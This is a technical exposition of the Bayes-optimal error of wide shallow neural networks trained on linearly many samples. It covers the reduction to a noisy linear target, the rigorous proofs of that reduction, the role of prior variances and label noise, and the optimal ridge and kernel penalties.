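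The formula depends on the activation, the priors and the noise only through two numbers. With $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_\star$ defined as for the known hidden layer, and an activation with mean zero, they are

$$\rho=\Delta_a\Delta_1\kappa_1^2,\qquad \varepsilon_r=\Delta_a\kappa_\star^2+\Delta .$$

The effective signal $\rho$ is the variance of the target's linear part. The residual error $\varepsilon_r$ is the variance of the rest of the label, which consists of the target's nonlinear part and the label noise. The sum $\rho + \varepsilon_r$ is the error of always predicting zero.

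### From $kd$ weights to one overlap

The replica calculation compares the outputs of several networks drawn independently from the posterior, all at the same new input $x$. By the Nishimori property, the teacher behaves like one more such draw, so across teachers and training sets, the hidden weights of a posterior draw have the same Gaussian distribution as the teacher's. Any property that holds for nearly all Gaussian matrices, such as Gaussian equivalence, therefore also holds for nearly all posterior draws, even though the draws depend on the training data. For these draws, the output at a random input is close to Gaussian, with variance $\rho+\Delta_a\kappa_\star^2$.

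This settles the behaviour of one draw, but the error depends on how two draws are related. They come from the same training set, so their hidden weights could be correlated. Cui and colleagues conjecture that the outputs of any fixed number of draws are jointly Gaussian. They also make a non-specialisation conjecture, which says that no student unit aligns with any teacher unit. For teacher units with weight vectors $w^0_i$ and student units with weight vectors $w_j$, the largest overlap $w^0_i\cdot w_j/d$ should be of order $1/\sqrt d$, as it would be (up to logarithms) for two unrelated random matrices.

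Non-specialisation removes the nonlinear part of the covariance between two draws. By the expansion behind Gaussian equivalence, the covariance between a hidden unit of one draw and a hidden unit of the other is $\kappa_1^2$ times their overlap, plus cubic terms of order $d^{-3/2}$ if the activation is odd and every overlap is of order $1/\sqrt d$. The covariance of the outputs sums over all $k^2$ pairs of units and divides by $k$, so the cubic terms contribute at most about $k\,d^{-3/2}$, which vanishes. The same bound for the linear terms is $k/\sqrt d$, which grows, so many small overlaps can add up to a linear contribution of order one even though no single unit resembles a teacher unit.

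The linear part of a network's output is $\kappa_1 v\cdot x/\sqrt d$, where $v=W^\top a/\sqrt k$ has $d$ entries, so it depends on the $kd$ hidden weights and $k$ readouts only through $v$. Under the prior, the entries of $v$ are Gaussian with variance $\Delta_a\Delta_1$. Two independent posterior draws, with vectors $v$ and $v'$, have overlap $q=v\cdot v'/d$, which ranges from zero without data to $\Delta_a\Delta_1$ when the learner knows $v$ exactly. The linear parts of the two outputs have covariance $\kappa_1^2q$.

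The Bayes-optimal excess error is half the mean squared difference between two posterior draws, which equals their common variance minus their covariance. Adding the label noise gives

$$\varepsilon=\varepsilon_r+\rho-\kappa_1^2q .$$

### Is non-specialisation plausible?

Cui and colleagues base the conjecture on the results of Aubin and colleagues for a small number of hidden units. Those results suggest that alignment requires $\alpha$ to be at least of order $k$, but here $\alpha$ stays constant while $k$ goes to infinity. This is an extrapolation, because Aubin and colleagues hold $k$ constant as $d$ goes to infinity, whereas here $k$ and $d$ grow together.

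A rough count of information supports the same conclusion. A single hidden unit accounts for about $1/k$ of the output's variance. With label noise, all $n$ samples therefore carry information of order $n/k$ about that unit, even for a learner who knows every other weight. This amount stays constant as $d$ grows, whereas locating a direction in $d$ dimensions to any fixed accuracy requires information of order $d$.

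Nguyen and Barbier later proved a related result for teachers whose readout weights are all equal. They showed that, for weight vectors of length one, the squared overlap between distinct teacher and student units is on average of order $1/d$. This is weaker than non-specialisation, because a student that had recovered every teacher unit, but in a random order, would also satisfy it.

The evidence for joint Gaussianity was similarly indirect. Cui and colleagues checked numerically that the outputs of random networks with three and nine hidden layers become Gaussian as $d$ grows to about 1,000. They drew the weights from the prior and tested one network at a time.

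### The quadratic equation

It remains to find $q$. The replica method expresses the average logarithm of the posterior's normalising constant as the extremum of a function of $q$ and a companion variable $\hat q$. It assumes that every pair of draws has the same overlap, which is correct in the Bayes-optimal setting. Setting both derivatives to zero gives

$$\hat q=\frac{\alpha\kappa_1^2}{\varepsilon},\qquad q=\frac{(\Delta_a\Delta_1)^2\,\hat q}{1+\Delta_a\Delta_1\,\hat q}.$$

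In the second equation, $q$ is the mean square of the best estimate of a Gaussian number of variance $\Delta_a\Delta_1$ observed through Gaussian noise of variance $1/\hat q$. So the learner knows each entry of $v$ as well as it would from one such noisy observation. By the first equation, this observation becomes more precise with more samples per dimension and less precise with a larger prediction error $\varepsilon$. The prediction error takes the place of the label noise because, when the learner estimates one entry of $v$, its uncertainty about the others also acts as noise in the labels.

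Substituting $q$ into the expression for the error yields

$$\varepsilon=\varepsilon_r+\frac{\rho\,\varepsilon}{\varepsilon+\alpha\rho},$$

and multiplying out gives

$$\varepsilon^2+\varepsilon\,(\alpha\rho-\rho-\varepsilon_r)-\alpha\rho\,\varepsilon_r=0 .$$

If $\alpha$, $\rho$ and $\varepsilon_r$ are positive, the product of the two roots is negative, so exactly one root is positive. It is the Bayes limit, including label noise:

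$$\varepsilon=\tfrac12\Big[\varepsilon_r+(1-\alpha)\rho+\sqrt{\big(\varepsilon_r+(1-\alpha)\rho\big)^2+4\alpha\rho\,\varepsilon_r}\,\Big].$$

At $\alpha=0$ the root is $\rho+\varepsilon_r$, as expected. As $\alpha$ grows, the error falls towards $\varepsilon_r$, with a remaining gap of about $\varepsilon_r/\alpha$.

The equation for $q$ in the main text of Cui and colleagues has an extra factor of $1/2$. With that factor, $q$ could never exceed half of $\Delta_a\Delta_1$, and the error would level off at $\varepsilon_r+\rho/2$. This cannot be right, because ordinary linear regression with many more samples than dimensions learns the whole linear part and reaches $\varepsilon_r$, and no method can beat the Bayes limit. The derivation for one hidden layer in their appendix does not have the factor and leads to the quadratic above.

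The width ratio $\gamma$ does not appear in the formula, so the hidden layer's width makes no difference once it is large enough for averages over units to be close to their expected values. The readout weights enter only through $\|a\|^2/k$, which is close to $\Delta_a$ for a typical teacher. Telling the learner the readout weights would therefore not lower the limit, whereas telling it the hidden weights lowers the limit a great deal.

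Cui and colleagues also allow correlated inputs. If the input covariance has eigenvalues $z_1,\dots,z_d$, the equation becomes

$$\varepsilon=\varepsilon_r+\frac1d\sum_{j=1}^d\frac{\rho z_j\,\varepsilon}{\varepsilon+\alpha\rho z_j},$$

where the Gaussian variable in the definitions of $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_\star$ now has variance $\Delta_1$ times the average eigenvalue.

As with a known hidden layer, the nonzero mean of plain ReLU matters only when there are no data, so the limit at $\alpha>0$ is the same as for ReLU shifted to have mean zero.

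### The equivalent noisy linear target

The equation for $\varepsilon$ has the same form as the one for a known hidden layer. To get from one to the other, replace the $k$ features by the $d$ inputs, all eigenvalues by 1, the prior variance $\Delta_a$ by $\rho$, and the noise $\Delta$ by $\varepsilon_r$. In other words, the limit is that of Bayesian linear regression on labels from

$$y=\sqrt\rho\,\frac{\theta\cdot x}{\sqrt d}+\sqrt{\varepsilon_r}\,\xi',$$

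where $\theta$ has independent standard Gaussian entries and $\xi'$ is a fresh standard Gaussian number for each example. Cui and colleagues confirmed the match by a separate replica calculation for this linear target, which gives the same normalising constant for the posterior as well as the same error.

The two targets are still different functions. Without label noise, the teacher always returns the same label for the same input, while the linear target returns a different one each time. A learner who could choose the inputs could detect this by repeating an input. With random inputs in high dimension, no two training examples are close, so the difference does not help the learner.

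The equivalence also compares two learners, each trained on labels from its own target. It does not by itself show that a linear method trained on the network's labels reaches the limit, as Camilli, Tieplova and colleagues (2025) point out in *Information-theoretic reduction of deep neural networks to linear models*. Cui and colleagues show separately that ridge regression reaches the limit with the right penalty.

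### Why the nonlinear part acts as noise

The remainder is the teacher's noiseless output minus its linear part, and it has variance $\Delta_a\kappa_\star^2$. To predict the remainder at a new input, the learner needs training examples whose remainders are correlated with it. For an odd activation, the correlation between the remainders at $x$ and $x'$, averaged over teachers, is of order $(x\cdot x'/d)^3$. For two random inputs, $x\cdot x'/d$ is of order $1/\sqrt d$, so the correlation is of order $d^{-3/2}$. The share of the remainder's variance that $n$ examples can explain is roughly $n$ times the squared correlation, or $n/d^3$. With $n=\alpha d$ this is $\alpha/d^2$, which goes to zero as $d$ grows.

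Shifted ReLU also has a quadratic part, whose remainders have correlations of order $1/d$. The share that $n$ examples explain is then of order $n/d^2$, which still vanishes when $n$ is proportional to $d$.

This argument covers predictors that combine the training labels linearly, as kernel methods do. Non-specialisation prevents a more general learner from identifying the hidden units and computing the remainder from them, because $\alpha d$ samples contain too little information about any one unit.

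The posterior mean is therefore linear in $x$. Every posterior draw is a nonlinear network, but the nonlinear remainders of different draws are uncorrelated, so they cancel in the average. A single draw keeps its own remainder, which is uncorrelated with the teacher's. Even as $\alpha\to\infty$, its error including noise tends to $\Delta+2\Delta_a\kappa_\star^2$, compared with $\Delta+\Delta_a\kappa_\star^2$ for the posterior mean. With few samples, a single draw can predict worse than the constant zero. For $\tanh(2z)$ with prior variances of 1 and $\Delta=0.1$, it does so until $\alpha$ reaches about 1.16.

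The hidden weights of a posterior draw carry some information about the teacher, since $W^\top a$ must align with the teacher's linear part. Barbier and colleagues call it "weak feature learning" when, as here, a network adapts to its task but its hidden weights have zero overlap with the teacher's.

### What knowing the hidden layer is worth

For a learner who knows $W$, the remainder is a linear combination of known functions rather than noise, so the error falls towards $\Delta$ as $n/k$ grows. If the learner does not know $W$, the error stays above $\Delta+\Delta_a\kappa_\star^2$.

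The table compares the two limits for the previous section's example, with $\tanh(2z)$, prior variances of 1, $\Delta=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.5$. Here $\rho\approx0.532$ and $\varepsilon_r\approx0.203$. The learned share of the linear part is $\kappa_1^2q/\rho=\alpha\rho/(\varepsilon+\alpha\rho)$.

| $\alpha=n/d$ | $n/k$ | Hidden layer unknown, with noise | Hidden layer unknown, excess | Share of linear part learned | Hidden layer known, with noise |
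|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.735 | 0.635 | 0 | 0.735 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.644 | 0.544 | 0.17 | 0.439 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.565 | 0.465 | 0.32 | 0.279 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.446 | 0.346 | 0.54 | 0.173 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.329 | 0.229 | 0.76 | 0.130 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.249 | 0.149 | 0.91 | 0.111 |
| unlimited | unlimited | 0.203 | 0.103 | 1 | 0.100 |

When the hidden layer is unknown, the error is at least 0.203 for every value of $\alpha$, whereas just two samples per readout weight give an error of 0.173 when it is known.

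The difference is even larger without label noise. A learner who knows $W$ predicts perfectly from $n=k$ samples onwards. If $W$ is unknown and the activation is nonlinear, $\varepsilon_r$ is still positive at $\Delta=0$, so the error declines smoothly and never reaches zero. With unknown $W$, prediction is perfect only if the activation is linear and there is no noise, from $\alpha=1$ onwards.

"Unlimited" in the last row means that $d$ goes to infinity first and $\alpha$ afterwards. Real networks have finite $d$, so a large enough training set falls outside this regime. With $d=200$ and $k=100$, for example, there is one sample per hidden weight at $\alpha=100$, and the formula is no longer reliable.

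### A Monte Carlo test

Because the derivation was not rigorous, Cui and colleagues compared the formula with direct sampling from the posterior. They used a recent Gibbs sampler by Piccioli, Troiani and Zdeborová, which redraws groups of variables in turn, each from its distribution given all the others. Each of the 20 teachers had $k=d=1000$ and the shifted ReLU activation $\max(z,0)-1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, so the sampler had to draw about a million weights. For each teacher, they discarded the first 15,000 iterations and measured the error over the next 15,000. The measured errors agreed well with the formula.

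This is good evidence for the whole chain of assumptions, since the sampler uses neither Gaussian equivalence nor non-specialisation, but it covers only one activation and one width ratio. Cui and colleagues assume odd activations for most of their derivation but argue that a mean of zero is enough. The simulation supports this, since its activation is not odd.

### From conjecture to theorem

Camilli, Tieplova and Barbier (2023), in *Fundamental limits of overparametrized shallow neural networks for supervised learning*, gave the first rigorous version. They prove that the network and the noisy linear target have the same Bayes-optimal error in any limit where

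$$\Big(1+\frac nd\Big)\Big(\frac nk+\frac{n}{d^{3/2}}+\frac1{\sqrt d}\Big)\to0 .$$

The term $n/k$ limits the theorem to networks with far more hidden units than training samples. The theorem applies when $n$ is proportional to $d$ and $k$ is much larger than both. If $k$ is proportional to $d$, it applies only when $n$ is much smaller than $d$, where the limit is the error of a learner without data. The three authors wrote that they could not tell whether the equivalence holds when all three sizes grow in proportion, the case covered by Cui and colleagues' conjecture. They also assume that a bounded function acts on the network's output before the noise is added, which strictly speaking excludes plain regression.

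The proof connects the two targets through a family of intermediate ones. For $t$ between 0 and 1, the label comes from $\sqrt{1-t}$ times the network's output plus $\sqrt t$ times the output of the noisy linear target. The learner knows this rule, so the Nishimori property holds at every $t$. It then suffices to show that the average logarithm of the posterior's normalising constant, divided by $n$, hardly changes with $t$, because the error follows from this quantity.

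The difficult part of its derivative is a sum over all pairs of different training examples, about $n^2$ terms. Each term is small because two random inputs are nearly orthogonal, but a crude bound on so many terms is not good enough. The 2025 proof by Camilli and colleagues shows that the leading contributions within each term cancel. To do so it adds a second path, which gradually rotates the hidden weights into an independent copy of themselves. The result no longer needs a hidden layer much wider than the training set. If $m$ is the smaller of $d$ and $k$, the information that each sample carries, on average, about the unknowns differs between the two targets by at most a constant times

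$$\Big(1+\sqrt{\frac nm}+\frac nm\Big)\frac1{\sqrt m}.$$

When $n$, $d$ and $k$ grow in proportion, this is of order $1/\sqrt d$. Camilli and colleagues conclude that the Bayes-optimal errors of the two targets coincide in the limit, and the formula then follows from known theorems on linear targets. The proof removes one hidden layer at a time, so it also covers deep networks, but a single hidden layer needs only one step. The proof assumes standard Gaussian weights, but the result extends to other prior variances because one can absorb $\Delta_1$ into the activation and $\Delta_a$ into a constant in front of the output.

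The activation must be odd and have bounded first and second derivatives. $\tanh(2z)$ meets these conditions, so the theorem covers the example in the table. Shifted ReLU does not, because it is not odd and has a kink at zero, so only the replica derivation and the simulation support the formula for that activation. The theorem on the error also gives no rate of convergence, so it does not bound the gap between the formula and the error of a network with $d=500$.

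The bound still goes to zero when $n$ grows faster than $d$, as long as $n$ is much smaller than $d^{3/2}$ and $k$ is proportional to $d$. Throughout this range, additional samples leave the Bayes-optimal error at $\varepsilon_r$. Camilli and colleagues expect the reduction to a linear target to break down when $n$ is of order $d^2$, because the number of samples is then comparable to the number of weights.

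## How prior variances and noise set the limit

The variances $\Delta_a$, $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta$ change the limit only through the effective signal $\rho$ and the residual error $\varepsilon_r$. Dividing the formula for the limit by $\rho$ leaves a single ratio, $r=\varepsilon_r/\rho$:

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\rho}=\tfrac12\Big[r+1-\alpha+\sqrt{(r+1-\alpha)^2+4\alpha r}\,\Big].$$

The signal $\rho$ sets the units of the error, and $r$ sets the shape of the learning curve.

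The examples below all have a hidden layer that the learner does not know, $n=\alpha d$ samples and, unless stated otherwise, $\Delta_a=1$.

### The readout variance

The readout variance multiplies the linear and nonlinear parts of the target equally. Written out,

$$r=\frac{\kappa_\star^2}{\Delta_1\kappa_1^2}+\frac{\Delta}{\Delta_a}\,\frac{1}{\Delta_1\kappa_1^2},$$

so only the ratio $\Delta/\Delta_a$ matters. Doubling both variances doubles the error at every $\alpha$ and changes nothing else. If there is no label noise, $\Delta_a$ is just a choice of units.

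With label noise, a larger $\Delta_a$ helps the learner in relative terms because stronger readouts make the noise smaller relative to the teacher's output. But they amplify the teacher's nonlinear part as much as its linear part, so $r$ cannot fall below its first term. For the sign activation, which outputs $+1$ or $-1$, that term is $\pi/2-1\approx0.571$.

### The hidden-weight variance

The input to each hidden unit has variance $\Delta_1$, which therefore determines how much of the activation's curve the unit uses. The effect depends on the activation:

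- For sign, the scale of the input is irrelevant and $\Delta_1$ drops out. The linear part is $2\Delta_a/\pi$ and the nonlinear part is $(1-2/\pi)\Delta_a$.
- For ReLU, multiplying the input by a positive constant multiplies the output by the same constant, so only the product $\Delta_a\Delta_1$ matters. Leaving aside the mean, the linear part is $0.25\,\Delta_a\Delta_1$ and the nonlinear part about $0.091\,\Delta_a\Delta_1$.
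- For activations that level off, such as tanh and erf, $\Delta_1$ changes the balance between the two parts.

The error function, $\mathrm{erf}(x)=\frac{2}{\sqrt\pi}\int_0^x e^{-t^2}dt$, is an S-shaped curve between $-1$ and $1$ that allows exact formulas. With $s=2\Delta_1/(1+2\Delta_1)$,

$$\Delta_1\kappa_1^2=\frac2\pi\,s,\qquad \kappa_\star^2=\frac2\pi\,(\arcsin s-s).$$

For small $\Delta_1$, the linear part grows like $\Delta_1$ and the nonlinear part like $\Delta_1^3$, because the units stay in the nearly linear middle of their activation function. For very large $\Delta_1$, almost every unit saturates and the teacher behaves like one with sign activations. The table gives the limits at $\alpha=2$.

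| Activation | $\Delta_1$ | Linear part, $\rho$ | Nonlinear part | Limit, $\Delta=0$ | Limit with noise, $\Delta=0.25$ | Excess, $\Delta=0.25$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| erf | 0.25 | 0.212 | 0.004 | 0.008 | 0.350 | 0.100 |
| erf | 1 | 0.424 | 0.040 | 0.074 | 0.434 | 0.184 |
| erf | 4 | 0.566 | 0.131 | 0.225 | 0.571 | 0.321 |
| sign | any | 0.637 | 0.363 | 0.557 | 0.872 | 0.622 |
| ReLU | 1 | 0.250 | 0.091 | 0.148 | 0.461 | 0.211 |

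The targets differ in variance, so their excess errors should be compared after dividing each by the variance of the noiseless target. Without label noise, the unexplained shares for the three erf teachers are 4%, 16% and 32%, ordered from smallest to largest hidden weights, so the teacher with the smallest weights is by far the easiest to learn. With $\Delta=0.25$, the shares are 46%, 40% and 46%, and the middle teacher is the easiest, because small hidden weights make the signal weak compared with the label noise and large ones make it strongly nonlinear.

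The table shows how much the prior variances change the numerical predictions of the theorem Camilli and colleagues proved in 2023. As they remark, allowing unequal variances would not add much to the theorem itself.

Erf is the only activation in the table that meets the conditions of the 2025 theorem by Camilli and colleagues. The evidence for sign includes numerical checks of quantities used in the formula. Cui and colleagues compared the predicted covariance between units in deep random networks with simulations at $d=500$, and found a relative squared difference of about 0.008 for sign and 0.004 for erf.

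For sign units, $\Delta=0$ has to mean that the sizes grow first and the noise then shrinks to zero. If the labels were exact and there were clearly more samples than hidden units, only one set of sign patterns could reproduce them, up to relabelling and flipping units. A brute-force search could in principle find that set and then learn about each hidden unit separately. Any fixed amount of noise rules this out at large sizes.

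### Label noise

Label noise adds to $\varepsilon_r$ and so harms the learner twice. It makes the test labels less predictable, and it makes the training labels less informative. Differentiating the formula gives

$$\frac{d\varepsilon}{d\Delta}=1+\frac{\rho+\varepsilon_r-\varepsilon}{\sqrt{(\varepsilon_r+(1-\alpha)\rho)^2+4\alpha\rho\,\varepsilon_r}} .$$

The fraction is positive whenever the learner has any data, so the total error rises by more than the added noise. The limits for sign units are as follows.

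| $\alpha$ | Limit, $\Delta=0$ | Limit with noise, $\Delta=0.25$ | Excess, $\Delta=0.25$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.250 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.696 | 1.003 | 0.753 |
| 2 | 0.557 | 0.872 | 0.622 |
| 10 | 0.401 | 0.674 | 0.424 |
| unlimited | 0.363 | 0.613 | 0.363 |

At $\alpha=2$, label noise of variance 0.25 raises the excess error only from 0.557 to 0.622, because the teacher's nonlinear part already acts as noise of variance 0.363. The same noise raises the excess error of the erf teacher with $\Delta_1=0.25$ about twelvefold, from 0.008 to 0.100.

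Nearly linear teachers are most sensitive to noise around $\alpha=1$. When $r$ is small, the error there is approximately $\sqrt{\rho\,\varepsilon_r}$, which rises steeply as $\varepsilon_r$ increases from zero. For the erf teacher with $\Delta_1=0.25$, a noise variance of 0.001 raises the limit at $\alpha=1$ from 0.0318 to 0.0357, an increase of almost four times the noise variance. Dobriban and Wager show that ridge regression with a strong signal has a sharp transition at this point however the inputs are correlated, so the sensitivity is not limited to independent inputs.

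### The best ridge penalty

Ridge regression on the raw inputs chooses $w$ to minimise

$$\sum_{\mu=1}^n\Big(y_\mu-\frac{w\cdot x_\mu}{\sqrt d}\Big)^2+\lambda\|w\|^2 .$$

The best penalty is $\lambda=\varepsilon_r/\rho=r$, and it reaches the Bayes limit. It has the same form as the penalty $\Delta/\Delta_a$ for a known hidden layer, with the noise and signal of the equivalent linear target replacing $\Delta$ and $\Delta_a$.

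Cui and colleagues also derive it directly from the error at an arbitrary penalty. For independent inputs their equations reduce to

$$\varepsilon(\lambda)=\varepsilon_r+\frac{\rho\,t^2+\varepsilon(\lambda)/\alpha}{(1+t)^2},\qquad \alpha t=\lambda+\frac{t}{1+t},$$

where $t$ is an effective penalty that the second equation determines. Setting the derivative of the error with respect to $t$ to zero gives $\varepsilon=\alpha\rho t$. Substituting this into the first equation yields $\alpha t=r+t/(1+t)$, and comparison with the second gives $\lambda=r$.

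The best penalty does not depend on the number of samples, and correlations between the inputs do not change it if their average variance stays the same. Cui and colleagues point out that Sahraee-Ardakan and co-workers had already found the same penalty for infinitely wide teachers. *Regularization in High-Dimensional Regression and Classification via Random Matrix Theory* (2020) shows that no method that rescales the singular values of the data matrix can beat ridge regression with the Bayes-optimal penalty.

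Without the division by $\sqrt d$, the penalty to enter in software is $rd$, about 285 for noiseless sign units and $d=500$. If the software also averages the loss over samples, the penalty is $rd/n=r/\alpha$. The objective in the main text of Cui and colleagues has a factor of one half on the penalty but not on the squared errors. Their formula for the best penalty holds when both terms have the same factor, so the best penalty for the objective as printed is $2r$.

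### The cost of wrong variances

Computing the penalty from wrong variances increases the generalisation error only if it makes the ratio $r$ wrong. Overestimating $\Delta_a$ and $\Delta$ by the same factor leaves $r$ unchanged, as does misestimating $\Delta_1$ if the units are sign units. Other mistakes change the penalty, and the next table shows the resulting generalisation error for noiseless sign units, where the correct value of $r$ is 0.571.

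| Penalty | $\alpha=1$ | $\alpha=2$ | $\alpha=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | diverges | 0.727 | 0.404 |
| $r/10$ | 1.034 | 0.664 | 0.403 |
| $r/2$ | 0.721 | 0.574 | 0.402 |
| $r$ (Bayes limit) | 0.696 | 0.557 | 0.401 |
| $2r$ | 0.717 | 0.578 | 0.403 |
| $10r$ | 0.858 | 0.756 | 0.473 |

A penalty that is wrong by a factor of two raises the error by less than 4% in every column. A factor of ten can raise it much more, and whether too small or too large is worse depends on the amount of data. At $\alpha=1$, a penalty ten times too small gives an error of 1.034, which is worse than always predicting zero. At $\alpha=10$, a penalty ten times too small barely changes the error, while one ten times too large raises it by 18%.

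For $\alpha>1$, the error of unpenalised least squares is $\varepsilon_r\,\alpha/(\alpha-1)$. This is the formula for a known hidden layer, with $d$ in place of $k$ and $\varepsilon_r$ in place of $\Delta$. For $\alpha<1$, the exact fit with the smallest norm has error $\varepsilon_r/(1-\alpha)+\rho(1-\alpha)$. Both errors diverge as $\alpha$ approaches 1. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, analyse this smallest-norm fit and recover the rise and second fall in error known as "double descent".

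Using the penalty $\Delta/\rho$ is an easy mistake, which counts only the label noise as noise. For sign units at $\alpha=2$ with noiseless labels, this means no penalty, and the error is 0.727 instead of 0.557. With $\Delta=0.25$, the penalty is 0.393 instead of 0.963, and the error including noise is 0.914 instead of 0.872. Using no penalty at this noise level would give 1.227, barely better than the 1.25 from always predicting zero.

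A wrong $\Delta_1$ can be just as harmful for a saturating activation. If the teacher has noiseless erf units with $\Delta_1=4$ but the learner assumes $\Delta_1=0.25$, the learner uses a penalty of 0.020 instead of 0.232. The error rises from 0.346 to 0.578 at $\alpha=1$, and from 0.225 to 0.253 at $\alpha=2$.

These figures are for ridge regression with a penalty computed from the assumed variances. They do not directly apply to sampling a whole network under wrong priors, because the data can shift the overall size of the sampled weights away from the assumed value.

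### Why only the mean and variance of the prior matter

The formulas assume Gaussian weights, but the limit should be the same for other weight distributions with independent entries, mean zero and the same variances. The vector $v=W^\top a/\sqrt k$ determines the target's linear part. Its entries and the inputs to the hidden units are sums of many small independent terms, so by the central limit theorem they are close to Gaussian whatever the weight distribution, with variances $\Delta_a\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_1$ respectively.

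As with a known hidden layer, ridge regression therefore reaches the same error for all these priors. A learner could do better only by exploiting the shape of the prior, such as the fact that every hidden weight is $+1$ or $-1$. That would require information about individual weights, which $\alpha d$ noisy labels do not provide.

This argument is not a proof, and Cui and colleagues leave open which weight distributions their equivalence covers. But it has good numerical support from a more demanding setting. In *Optimal generalisation and learning transition in extensive-width shallow neural networks near interpolation* (2025), Barbier, Camilli and colleagues sampled the posterior of networks with hidden weights of $\pm1$ and $n$ proportional to $d^2$. The errors matched the theory for Gaussian weights up to a threshold in $n/d^2$, and the shape of the prior mattered only beyond it. With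 $n$ proportional to $d$, a learner is always far below that threshold.

The argument depends on having many hidden units that each contribute little to the output. If a few readout weights were large enough that each of their units contributed a fixed share of the output, the learner could identify those units from a number of samples proportional to $d$.

### Estimating the variances from data

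To choose the penalty, the learner needs only $\rho$ and $\varepsilon_r$, and can estimate both from the training set. For independent standard Gaussian inputs, the average of $y\,x$ is the coefficient vector of the target's linear part, and its squared length is $\rho$. Multiplying $y_\mu x_\mu$ by $y_\nu x_\nu$ for different examples avoids the bias that comes from squaring the noise:

$$\hat\rho=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{\mu\neq\nu}y_\mu y_\nu\,(x_\mu\cdot x_\nu),\qquad \hat\varepsilon_r=\frac1n\sum_\mu y_\mu^2-\hat\rho .$$

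The first estimate is correct on average for any teacher, and its random error shrinks like $1/\sqrt d$. If the labels have a nonzero mean, as with plain ReLU, the learner should subtract it first. When $n>d$, the learner can also use the textbook estimate of $\varepsilon_r$, which is the sum of squared residuals from unpenalised least squares divided by $n-d$. With a weak signal or a small $d$, $\hat\rho$ can be close to zero or even negative, so choosing the penalty on held-out data is safer. The estimates don't need to be very precise, because a factor of two does little harm in the example above.

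For sign units, these two estimates determine the variances that matter, since $\Delta_1$ plays no role, $\Delta_a=\pi\rho/2$, and $\Delta$ is what remains of $\varepsilon_r$. For erf units, different sets of variances can give the same $\rho$ and $\varepsilon_r$. For example, a noiseless teacher with $\Delta_1=4$ and $\Delta_a=1$ has the same values of both as one with $\Delta_1=1$, $\Delta_a=4/3$ and label noise of variance 0.078. The two teachers have the same limit including noise at every $\alpha$ and the same best penalty, but their excess errors differ by 0.078. One can therefore compare a network's error on noisy labels with the limit without knowing the three variances separately, but converting the result to an excess error requires $\Delta$.

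Real data have no teacher network whose variances one could recover, so the priors become settings to tune. *Predictive power of a Bayesian effective action* (2024) varies the priors of both layers in a Bayesian network with 1,000 hidden units and computes the predicted accuracy on two image-classification tasks. For handwritten digits (MNIST), stronger regularisation of either layer consistently improved predicted accuracy. For small colour photographs (CIFAR10), predicted accuracy was highest when the first layer was regularised at an intermediate strength.

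## Linear methods, random features and trained networks against the limit with linearly many samples

With $n=\alpha d$ samples from a wide random teacher whose hidden layer is unknown, a neural network can at best match linear regression. Cui and colleagues found that, with the right penalties, ridge regression on the raw inputs and kernel regression both reach the Bayes limit exactly. A student with random, frozen hidden weights has an error above this limit at any finite width.

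### Ridge regression reaches the limit

At the best penalty $r$, the ridge equations of the previous section reduce to $\varepsilon=\alpha\rho t$ and $\alpha t=r+t/(1+t)$. Multiplying the second by $\rho$ and substituting $t=\varepsilon/(\alpha\rho)$ gives the equation for the Bayes limit, $\varepsilon=\varepsilon_r+\rho\,\varepsilon/(\varepsilon+\alpha\rho)$.

Cui and colleagues obtained the ridge equations by applying a known theorem to the equivalent noisy linear target. Ridge regression has the same error when it trains on the network's labels. Its predictions are linear in the labels, so its error, averaged over teachers, depends only on the covariances between labels. For an odd activation, these covariances match those of the linear target except for the cubic terms of order $d^{-3/2}$ described earlier. The cubic terms for all pairs of training examples form an $n\times n$ matrix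 whose overall size is of order $n\,d^{-3/2}$, which vanishes as $d$ grows if $n$ is proportional to $d$.

In simulations with a noiseless $\tanh(2z)$ teacher, $d=500$, $k=700$ and prior variances of 1, the errors of tuned ridge regression fell on the theoretical curve for the limit.

### Kernel regression and its hidden penalty

Kernel regression predicts with a weighted sum $\sum_\mu c_\mu K(x,x_\mu)$ over the training examples, where the function $K$ measures how similar two inputs are. The coefficients solve $(K+\lambda I)c=y$, where $K$ now stands for the $n\times n$ matrix of similarities between training inputs. The kernels that matter here come from infinitely wide random-features students. If such a student has activation $\tilde\sigma$ and hidden weights $w$ with variance 1, its kernel is

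$$K(x,x')=\mathbb{E}_w\Big[\tilde\sigma\Big(\frac{w\cdot x}{\sqrt d}\Big)\,\tilde\sigma\Big(\frac{w\cdot x'}{\sqrt d}\Big)\Big].$$

Let $\tilde\kappa_1$ and $\tilde\kappa_\star$ be the strengths of the linear and nonlinear parts of $\tilde\sigma$. Two different random inputs are nearly orthogonal, so their similarity is close to $\tilde\kappa_1^2\,x\cdot x'/d$. The similarity of an input with itself is $\tilde\kappa_1^2+\tilde\kappa_\star^2$. If $X$ is the matrix of training inputs, then

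$$K+\lambda I\;\approx\;\tilde\kappa_1^2\left[\frac{XX^\top}{d}+\frac{\lambda+\tilde\kappa_\star^2}{\tilde\kappa_1^2}\,I\right].$$

Ridge regression on the raw inputs solves the same system with its own penalty in place of the fraction. Kernel regression is therefore ridge regression in disguise, and the kernel's nonlinear part supplies a penalty of $\tilde\kappa_\star^2/\tilde\kappa_1^2$ even when $\lambda=0$. Setting the fraction equal to the best ridge penalty $r$ gives the best kernel penalty:

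$$\lambda^\star=\tilde\kappa_1^2\,r-\tilde\kappa_\star^2 .$$

If the kernel has the teacher's activation and hidden-weight variance, this simplifies to $\lambda^\star=\Delta/\Delta_a$. Averaged over teachers, the covariance of the teacher's outputs at two inputs is exactly $\Delta_a K(x,x')$, whatever the number of hidden units. Kernel regression with this $K$ and penalty $\Delta/\Delta_a$ is therefore the best predictor that is linear in the labels, for every $n$, $d$ and $k$. The Bayes-optimal predictor may depend nonlinearly on the labels, but this does not improve generalisation when $n$ is proportional to $d$.

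Without label noise, the best penalty for this kernel is zero, so fitting every training label exactly is optimal. The error of an exact linear fit to the raw inputs, however, diverges at $\alpha=1$. The kernel avoids this divergence because its nonlinear part can fit what a linear function cannot.

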